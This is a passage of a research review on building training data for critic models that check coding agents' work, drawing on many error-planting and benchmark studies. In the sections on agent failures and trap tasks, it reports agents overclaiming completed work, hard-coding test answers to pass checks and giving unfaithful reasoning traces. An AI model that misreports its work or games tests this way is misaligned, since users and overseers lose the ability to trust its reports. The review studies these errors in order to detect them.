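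METR estimates that maintainers would reject about half of the passing changes. This estimate adjusts for how strict the reviewers were, since they accepted only 68% of the human-written changes that the projects had merged.

The reasons for rejection changed from one model to the next. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed the tests more often than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but reviewers also found more passing changes that didn't solve the problem or had bugs. With Claude Opus 4, many rejections shifted from failed tests to poorly written code that passed them. Sonnet 4.5 mainly improved code quality. Ordinary bugs became less common over the whole period, despite the early increase in bugs that the tests missed.

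*Do Newer Models Produce Better Patches?* (Sun, Ståhl and colleagues, 2026) compares an older and a newer model from each of two families on 300 repair tasks. Claude Opus 4.6 solved 133 and the older Sonnet 4 solved 108, while DeepSeek V3.2 solved 133 and the older R1 solved 79. On tasks that both models in a family solved, CodeQL, a program that searches code for known kinds of fault, found no clear difference between their patches.

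This is weak evidence that the newer models' working code is no better. The two Claude models had the same CodeQL result on 66 of 71 shared tasks, and the other five were too few for the statistical test to detect a difference. CodeQL's warnings are also a poor measure of bugs here, because by its count half of the human-written reference solutions made the code worse, compared with 5% to 15% of the models' solutions.

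For earlier generations of models, *A Survey of Bugs in AI-Generated Code* (2025) finds that newer versions within a model family usually produce fewer bugs. GPT-4 made many kinds of bugs less often than GPT-3.5 and Codex (the 2021 OpenAI model, not the later agent), but logic errors persisted.

### Why recent agents still fail

*Harbor Adapters and Harbor-Index* (Shi, Lin and colleagues, 2026) used a model judge to label 6,028 failed runs by Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro on hard tasks from 45 benchmarks. The most common problems were wrong factual answers, faulty algorithms and changes that broke hidden tests. All the agents still occasionally made trivial mistakes, such as syntax errors.

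The labels are approximate, since the judge's agreement with human annotators was only moderate (a kappa of 0.51). Some of the failures may also have come from flaws in the benchmarks. Shi and colleagues rejected about a third of the hardest tasks they reviewed for a new benchmark because the tasks were broken.

The mix of errors varies widely between models. In *SWE-Bench Pro* (2025), wrong solutions made up 35.9% of Claude Opus 4.1's failures and syntax errors another 24.2%, while Gemini 2.5's largest group was tool misuse, at 38.8%. *Pairing Matters* (2026) examined 1,100 failed runs by lightweight coding agents and attributed 32.9% to wrong or incomplete repairs and 35.1% to the agent getting stuck in a loop or using up its budget. A critic dataset that reflects one model's mistakes may therefore be a poor match for another's.

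*Claw-Eval* (2026) assigned a single label to each of 648 cases where a model failed the same task three times. It labeled 2.5% of them "hallucinated success", meaning that the agent reported an action it had never carried out, and 17.6% as a wrong value in a tool call, such as the wrong recipient. If an agent emailed the wrong person and then reported that it had emailed the right one, the label could record only one of these mistakes. The 2.5% is therefore compatible with the much higher share of misreporting in developers' complaints, where an episode can have several labels.

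These figures are shares of failures, so they don't show how often the agents failed, which depends heavily on the length of the job. *RoadmapBench* (Xu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) asked agents to build everything new in a software project's next version, typically a change of about 3,700 lines. The best model, Claude Opus 4.7, completed 39.1% of the 115 upgrades. With credit for finished parts, it scored 69%. Leading models solve more than 80% of the short repairs in SWE-bench Verified. Newer models may do better on the upgrades, but users also give better models longer jobs, so ordinary mistakes are unlikely to disappear from real use as quickly as they do from a fixed benchmark.

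### Which older categories to keep

Errors of logic are the most important to include in critic training data because they persist across generations and do harm. A quarter of the faulty-implementation episodes in Tang and colleagues' data damaged the code or another part of the system, compared with 8.5% of all episodes. By that count, faulty implementation was involved in about half of the damaging episodes. These figures are rough, since the model that judged severity agreed with the experts only 64% of the time, but the difference is large.

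Misused library functions and unhandled cases also belong in the data. *Assessing the Quality and Security of AI-Generated Code* (2025) used static analysis to find bugs in Java code written by five models. Between 9% and 19% of each model's bugs were misuses of a library function, such as ignoring an error it can return. Another 5% to 9% involved missing or invalid values. A contractor can plant either kind of bug in a short function.

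Critics need more context than CriticGPT had to detect errors in two other old categories. A change that breaks code elsewhere in the project is an ordinary bug, but a critic can detect the damage only by reading the other code or running the tests. An incomplete solution resembles the coverage flaws in the 2022 critiques of summaries, except that the critic must compare it with the developer's full request instead of a passage. The wrong factual answers in Shi and colleagues' failed runs are likewise a reason to keep the accuracy flaws from the 2022 dataset.

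Critic datasets need fewer examples of syntax errors and malformed commands. Agents still make these errors, and *Unreliable in Practice?* (2026) documents 86,726 compilation and runtime errors by seven models. But a compiler or command line usually reports such an error as soon as the code runs, so a critic adds little by finding it again.

Salesforce's *VIBEPASS*, a benchmark for finding and fixing subtle bugs, suggests that newer models still need training to find ordinary bugs. Leading models that score above 90% on standard code-writing tests struggle on this benchmark. A critic trained only on overclaiming and special-casing might learn to leave out an ordinary off-by-one error, just as CriticGPT omitted types of error that were rare among its planted bugs.

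## Adding the new errors to critic training data

A critic needs training examples of both the newer errors and ordinary bugs to learn to catch both. Developers can insert the newer errors deliberately, give a generator tasks that are likely to produce them, or collect them from real use.

### Three sources of examples

| Source | What goes in | Where the label comes from | Main cost | Errors it suits |
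| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Planting | A good output or a successful run, and a description of the error | The change itself, with a test or rerun to confirm the damage | Making the changes and rerunning agents | Crude special-casing, simple overclaims, errors spread over many steps |
| Trap tasks | A task in which the error tends to arise unprompted | A check built into the task | Designing the tasks and running agents many times | Special-casing, overclaiming, unfaithful traces |
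| Collecting | Records of real use | Annotators, sometimes with a model's help | Annotators' time | Overclaiming, errors spread over many steps |

Planting an error means editing a good output or telling a model to make a particular mistake. Overclaims are easy to plant. Suppose an agent read 74 of 240 proofs and said so in its report. Changing that sentence to "I read all 240 proofs" makes the report false, and the unchanged trajectory proves it. Crude special-casing is also easy to plant, by replacing a working function with a lookup of the test inputs.

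Planting a mistake in the middle of a long run takes more work, because the later steps have to follow from it. If a developer changes an agent's search so that it misses a file, but keeps the agent's later edit to that file, a critic could learn to look for the inconsistency instead of the bad search. The developer therefore has to change the step and let the agent continue from there. Unfaithful traces are the hardest to plant, because every line in one can be true.

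Trap tasks produce natural errors because nobody tells the generator to make them. In ImpossibleBench, an agent can pass the tests only by ignoring its instructions, so a program can label every passing solution as cheating. The file reviews in OverclaimBench produced 409 false claims of a complete review in 1,140 runs. Hints can also produce unfaithful traces, but individual traces remain hard to label.

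A critic could also learn to recognise the situations that lead agents into errors instead of the errors themselves. For example, if the agent cheats in every training run with contradictory tests, the critic can flag any run with contradictory tests. The training data should therefore include runs in which an agent faced the same situation and behaved well, such as the 152 OverclaimBench runs in which the agent admitted that its review was incomplete.

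Collected runs contain the errors that users encounter, but someone has to find and label them. The annotators of the AgentRx benchmark spent 62.5 hours labelling 170 failed runs. At that rate, it would take about 3,500 hours to label 9,533 runs, the number in a planted dataset described below. Collecting works best for overclaims, because annotators can judge many of them from the trajectory without further tests or reruns.

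*CORRECT* (2025) both collects errors and plants them. It starts with a small set of failed runs by teams of agents, labelled by people. A program matches each successful run with the most similar labelled failure, and a language model plants the same kind of error in the successful run. This produces many more examples from the same human labels, but any kind of error missing from the small set will also be missing from the large one.

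### Having models plant the errors

McAleese and colleagues suggested training models to plant more natural bugs. Training may be necessary because models that are only prompted to make mistakes often produce poor ones. When Wu, Kapur and colleagues (2025) briefly tried prompting in *Synthetic Error Injection Fails to Elicit Self-Correction In Language Models*, the model often announced that it was making a mistake or made an implausible one. They thought carefully chosen examples in the prompt might help.

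*BugPilot* (2025) compares bugs that a coding agent made on purpose with bugs it made by accident. To get deliberate bugs, the researchers told the agent to break something in a software project and confirm that it had done so. To get accidental ones, they told it to add a feature and kept the result if the change broke an existing test. The deliberate bugs lacked variety and were typically far simpler than real ones. The accidental bugs were the hardest for all three models tested. Both kinds were harder than the bugs in two earlier collections, SWE-smith and R2E-Gym.

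*BugPilot* uses its bugs to train agents that repair software, so it doesn't show whether accidental bugs also make better critics. Its selection rule would also leave out most special-casing, because special-cased code passes the existing tests. To collect special-casing in the same way, a developer would have to keep changes that pass the visible tests but fail held-out ones, then separate special-cased solutions from honest mistakes.

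*SPC* (2025) comes closer to McAleese and colleagues' suggestion by training the model that plants the errors. A model with 7 billion parameters learns to turn a correct step in a solution into a wrong one, and a critic tries to catch the error. To confirm that the changed step is wrong, another language model completes the solution several times from each version of the step. *SPC* uses the pair only if the original step leads to a correct answer at least 75% of the time and the changed step never does.

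This check supplies labels without human annotators. It also selects for mistakes the solver doesn't recover from, which users most need to know about. But it discards mistakes that the solver sometimes repairs, and long reasoning traces contain many of those. A critic trained only on the remaining mistakes would get little training in distinguishing mistakes that the solver later repairs from those that make its final answer wrong.

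*Toward Training Superintelligent Software Agents through Self-Play SWE-RL* (2025) instead rewards a model for planting bugs of suitable difficulty. The model receives a small penalty if the solving agent always or never repairs the bug, and a larger one if the bug is invalid. Otherwise, its reward rises as the solver's success rate falls. The paper also turns the solver's failed repairs into new bugs, which are natural errors because they come from attempts to fix the code. It trains a solver rather than a critic, but a critic could learn from the failed repairs too.

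Developers can also plant errors modeled on failures that others have observed. *A History-Aware Visually Grounded Critic for Computer Use Agents* (2026) does this for agents that operate a computer by looking at its screen. The planted mistakes include clicking just beside a button, acting before a page has loaded, and misjudging whether the task is complete. An agent that misjudges a task as complete is likely to report it as complete, so such a dataset could also help critics catch overclaiming.

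### Multiplication and Sudoku

Realistic planted errors are useful only if training on them helps with natural ones. Wu and colleagues test this under controlled conditions in their main experiment. They wanted to teach small models to notice and correct their own mistakes without reinforcement learning. The idea came from self-driving cars. A driving model trained only on perfect driving hasn't learned to recover when the car drifts, so developers shift the camera's position in a simulation and train the model to steer back.

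Wu and colleagues trained three models with 1 to 1.5 billion parameters, from the Qwen2.5, Gemma 3 and Llama 3.2 families, to multiply four-digit numbers and solve 4 × 4 Sudoku puzzles. They trained one copy of each model only on correct solutions and another on a mixture in which 20% of the solutions contained one to four planted mistakes. For example, a solution might give 9,872 + 86,380 as 106,252, continue with "Ah! I made a mistake", and then give the correct sum, 96,252. The training rewarded the model for predicting the admission and the correction, but not the mistake.

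To make the planted mistakes realistic, the researchers studied the mistakes that models made after training on correct solutions. For multiplication, they wrote a program that adds or drops a carry, changes one or two digits, or adds a small random number. They took 100 solutions with natural mistakes and had the program generate 10,000 mistakes at the same point in each. The program reproduced the exact natural mistake at least once in 95.3% to 99.0% of cases, depending on the model.

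For the main test, they cut solutions off just after the first mistake and checked whether the model trained on planted mistakes would recognise it. The natural mistakes came from the copy that had trained only on correct solutions. These are three of the results:

| Model and task | Recognised planted mistakes | Recognised natural mistakes |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen2.5, Sudoku | 94% | 8% |
| Gemma 3, multiplication | 83% | 20% |
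| Qwen2.5, multiplication | 100% | 78% |

The models did not always correct the mistakes they recognised. In multiplication, Qwen2.5 corrected 99% of planted mistakes but only 40% of natural ones. In a quarter of its failures on natural mistakes, it repeated the original wrong step. Training on planted mistakes raised the accuracy of final answers by less than 5 percentage points in multiplication. In Sudoku, it raised accuracy by about 10 points for Qwen2.5 and Llama but did not raise it for Gemma.

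Multiplication was the only task for which the researchers measured how well the program reproduced natural mistakes. Qwen2.5's drop from 94% to 8% in Sudoku could therefore come partly from planted mistakes that didn't resemble the natural ones. Gemma's result is stronger evidence, because the program reproduced 99% of Gemma's natural mistakes, yet Gemma recognised only a fifth of them.

Wu and colleagues considered two explanations for the poor recognition of natural mistakes. The first was that checking a multiplication step is about as hard as doing it, so a model that can't do the step can't check it either. They added Sudoku to test this, because checking a move only requires comparing it with the numbers already on the grid. Models recognized natural mistakes poorly there too. Wu and colleagues concluded that the second explanation was the main one: the planted mistakes didn't match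 the natural ones, which depend on the context in which the model makes them.

A possible explanation is that the program plants mistakes at random places, including many where the model would have calculated correctly. The model can recognise these mistakes because its own result is different. Natural mistakes occur where the model's calculation goes wrong, so calculating again may well give the same wrong result. The repeated wrong steps fit this explanation, although Wu and colleagues leave the exact mechanism open.

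High coverage does not rule out such a mismatch. If a program produces a particular mistake with probability *p*, the chance that the mistake appears at least once in *n* attempts is

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

In 10,000 attempts, the program has about a 95% chance of producing a given mistake at least once, even if it produces that mistake only three times in 10,000 on average. A dataset can therefore include a natural mistake and still consist almost entirely of other mistakes.

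The match in this experiment was often much closer than that. In about 70% of the Qwen2.5 cases and 30% of the Gemma cases, the program produced the exact natural mistake more than 15% of the time. Qwen2.5 also recognised far more of its natural mistakes than Gemma did, which suggests that a closer match may help. But the Qwen2.5 model was also specialised for mathematics, so the comparison can't separate the effect of the closer match from that of the specialisation.

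The results may not carry over to critics. The models were tiny, the tasks were artificial, and each model was in effect checking its own work. A separate critic may calculate correctly where the generator went wrong. This advantage shrinks if the critic and generator share much of their training, as did CriticGPT and ChatGPT, which both started from the same GPT-4 checkpoint. Yet training mostly on planted bugs improved CriticGPT's performance on natural ones, so the failure Wu and colleagues found is not inevitable, at least for ordinary bugs in short code.

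### Planted failures in agent runs

Kong, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *AEGIS*, planted errors in the work of agent teams on a much larger scale. They describe the procedure as follows:

1. A team of agents solves a task under settings that make its behaviour repeatable.
2. The researchers choose one or more agents and the errors each should make.
3. A language model changes what a chosen agent reads, or replaces what it writes, and the team continues.
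4. If the team now fails, the run enters the dataset, with the planted errors as its label.

The 14 error types come from MAST, the earlier study of natural team failures. They include withholding information from another agent and skipping a check. The finished dataset has 9,533 failed runs with 24,843 planted errors, an average of 2.6 per run. Between 34.1% and 76.5% of the attempts to plant errors made the team fail, depending on the team's design.

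The discarded attempts could help train a critic, because they include errors that the team repaired or that did no harm. The labels of the remaining runs also need some caution. If a run with three planted errors fails, at least one of them probably mattered, but not necessarily all three.

Kong and colleagues checked the labels by having three experts classify the errors in 100 runs without seeing which errors the program had planted. Kappa was 0.85 among the experts and 0.81 between the experts and the planted labels. People can therefore identify the planted errors from the text, which is necessary for training, but these errors may still differ from the ones that occur naturally.

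To compare the planted failures with real ones, the researchers converted each run into an embedding, a list of numbers that places texts with similar meanings close together. They then calculated a silhouette score, which is the average over all runs of

(*b* − *a*) / max(*a*, *b*)

where *a* is a run's average distance from the other runs in its own group, and *b* is its average distance from the runs in the other group. A score near 1 means that the groups are clearly separate, and a score near 0 means that they overlap. Planted and real failures scored 0.11. The distances between the centres of the groups also looked normal. The planted runs were 0.521 and 0.398 from two sets of real failures, which were themselves 0.490 apart.

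Kong and colleagues take this as evidence that the planted failures are realistic, but an embedding of a whole run may mostly reflect its subject and general wording. For example, if an agent ran 40 tests, the run's embedding will be almost the same whether its report says that all 40 pass or that all 200 pass, although only the second report contains an overclaim. Planted and natural failures can therefore overlap in an embedding and still differ in the details that a critic has to notice.

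A better test is to train a model on the planted failures and try it on natural ones. Kong and colleagues did this, using the failed team runs in Who&When as the natural failures. The model had to name the faulty agents and the type of error each had made. The table gives F1 scores for Qwen2.5-14B before and after training on the planted runs, and for OpenAI's o3 without that training.

| Task | Test runs | Qwen2.5-14B before | Qwen2.5-14B after | o3 |
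| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Name the faulty agent | Planted | 35.8 | 76.5 | 40.3 |
| Name the faulty agent | Natural | 49.9 | 51.1 | 53.1 |
| Name the error type | Planted | 20.2 | 27.5 | 22.4 |
| Name the error type | Natural | 1.6 | 9.9 | 14.9 |
| Match each agent with its error | Planted | 5.5 | 16.6 | 7.9 |
| Match each agent with its error | Natural | 0.0 | 4.0 | 7.4 |

Training raised the score for naming the faulty agent by 41 points on planted failures but by only 1 point on natural ones. The trained model scored higher than o3 on every measure for planted failures and lower on every measure for natural ones. Training also raised the score for naming the error type on natural failures by 8 points. Some of that gain may have come from practice at using the 14 categories, into which another language model had translated the natural runs' original labels.

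Results for other models were mixed. Qwen3-8B, used without a reasoning trace, improved from 27.8 to 45.5 at naming the faulty agent in natural failures. The reasoning version, trained by reinforcement learning, rose from 37.9 to 53.1 on natural failures but only from 34.6 to 36.1 on planted ones. Better recognition of planted errors can hardly explain all of its gain on natural failures. At the start of training, its reasoning often ran so long that its answers were cut off, so it may have improved mainly by learning to finish them.

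With each pass through the training data, the supervised models improved on planted failures, but their scores on natural failures peaked after two passes and then fell. Kong and colleagues think the models had begun to learn the style of the planted data, so they stopped at two passes. Because they used the natural test runs to choose this setting, the natural scores in the table may be slightly too high.

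A critic can identify the right agent but misdiagnose its error. In one natural failure, an agent supplied wrong ticket prices, and the team reached the wrong conclusion about an annual pass. A model trained on the planted data identified the right agent but attributed the failure to the agent stopping before the final comparison. Kong and colleagues count this as a success, although a user who read the critique would look for the wrong mistake.

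### A checker for formal mathematics

*FORMALRX* (Wang, Huang et al., 2026) tested transfer on a different task, translating mathematical statements into Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs. A translation can compile even if it changes the meaning of the original statement. For instance, Lean evaluates 3 − 5 as 0 if both are natural numbers.

The researchers had Claude Sonnet 4 plant errors from 28 categories in correct translations. About 52,500 faulty translations remained after a program removed those that did not compile and a model checked the labels. The researchers then trained models to judge a translation, name the error, find it and correct it. The real errors came from two outside datasets, ConsistencyCheck and EPLA, whose labels show only whether a translation is faithful.

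The largest trained model had an F1 score of 0.881 on planted errors and 0.596 on the natural errors in ConsistencyCheck. Much of this difference comes from the share of faulty translations in each test set, which was about three quarters in the planted set and about a third in ConsistencyCheck. A checker that called every translation faulty would score about 0.86 on the planted set and 0.50 on ConsistencyCheck.

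The comparison with the untrained model is more informative. Judging by the published precision and recall, training reduced false alarms on the planted set from about 67% of the correct translations to 18%, but on ConsistencyCheck only from about 31% to 27%. The share of natural errors the checker caught barely changed, from 64.0% to 65.4%. On EPLA, the F1 score did not improve at this model size, although it did for two smaller models. Wang, Huang and colleagues warn that some of EPLA's labels are doubtful.

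In most of these comparisons, the training helped on natural errors, but by less than scores on the planted test set suggested. Duan and colleagues' error locator also did much worse on natural errors than on planted ones, which is another reason not to judge a critic by its score on planted errors.

### Keeping the ranking with different faults

Planted errors may still be good enough for comparing models. *DataTrace* (Kwok, Lin and Luo, 2027) tested agents that look for the cause of faults in data pipelines, the chains of tables and programs that turn raw records into reports. In one example, a dashboard shows revenue of $124 million instead of $127 million because a table supplies the previous day's exchange rates.

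The researchers planted faults in working pipelines and compared the results with real incidents. They measured how much the two sets differed by the total variation distance,

½ × Σ |*p*ᵢ − *q*ᵢ|

where *p*ᵢ and *q*ᵢ are the shares of fault family *i* among the planted and the real faults. The distance was 1.0, the highest possible value, so no family occurred in both sets. Almost all the real incidents involved logic that did not match what the analyst wanted, and they produced no error message. The planted faults were mostly structural, such as a wrong link between two tables.

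Kwok and colleagues made this comparison with three models and ten real incidents. They later tested three newer models on 40 real incidents, using a broader set of planted faults. The table shows how often each model found the cause.

| Real incidents | Model | Planted faults | Real faults |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | GPT-5 | 43% | 70% |
| 10 | GPT-5 mini | 19% | 45% |
| 10 | GPT-4o mini | 11% | 10% |
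| 40 | GPT-5.6 Sol | 69% | 97% |
| 40 | DeepSeek V4 Flash | 41% | 5% |
| 40 | Gemini 3.5 Flash | 20% | 0% |

The models kept their ranking in both comparisons. This is weak evidence, since three models would fall into the same order by chance one time in six. Their scores did not carry over from planted faults to real ones. DeepSeek V4 Flash found the cause of 41% of the planted faults but only 5% of the real ones. Kwok and colleagues conclude that planted faults broaden what a benchmark tests but do not match the natural mix of faults.

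These comparisons used models that had not trained on the planted faults, so they don't show whether such training would help with real faults. A separate experiment by Kwok and colleagues is relevant to training critics. Planted faults are labeled, which makes it easy to reward a right answer, but a model can guess that answer without looking at the evidence. The researchers therefore recorded whether an agent had inspected at least half of the objects on the path from the cause to the symptom.

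Before training, a model with 30 billion parameters had an accuracy of 29.2% and lacked this evidence for 16.3% of its correct answers. Supervised training on example solutions raised that share to 52.1% and lowered accuracy to 17.1%. Reinforcement learning that also rewarded inspecting the evidence lowered the share to 5.4% and raised accuracy to 36.7%. All these tests used planted faults. The same idea could apply to overclaiming, where a critic that flags every confident report will often be right without checking the trajectory.

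### The missing comparison

None of these studies takes a critic trained on planted bugs in chat answers and tests it on the four newer kinds of error. Such a test may exist elsewhere, but the closest results here concern other tasks. Kong and colleagues' models are the closest to critics of trajectories, but they were trained on planted failures of agent teams, not on bugs in chat answers. Their natural test runs also have no labels for special-casing, overclaiming or unfaithful traces.

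A direct test would train several copies of one model as critics. One copy would train on ordinary planted bugs, and the others would also train on planted examples of the newer errors, natural examples from trap tasks, or both. During evaluation, every copy would have to receive the same input, including the tests and the trajectory, because the critic trained only on ordinary bugs might otherwise fail for lack of evidence. Each copy would also need practice with long trajectories that contain no planted error, so that a critic unfamiliar with the format is not mistaken for one that cannot recognise the error.

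The test set would need natural errors from real use and honest runs of similar length. Ideally, the errors would come from a model that supplied none of the training examples, because a critic can learn one model's phrasing. For unfaithful traces, the researchers would also need to give the critic the results of reruns, or compare its verdicts across sets of traces with known overall rates of unfaithfulness.
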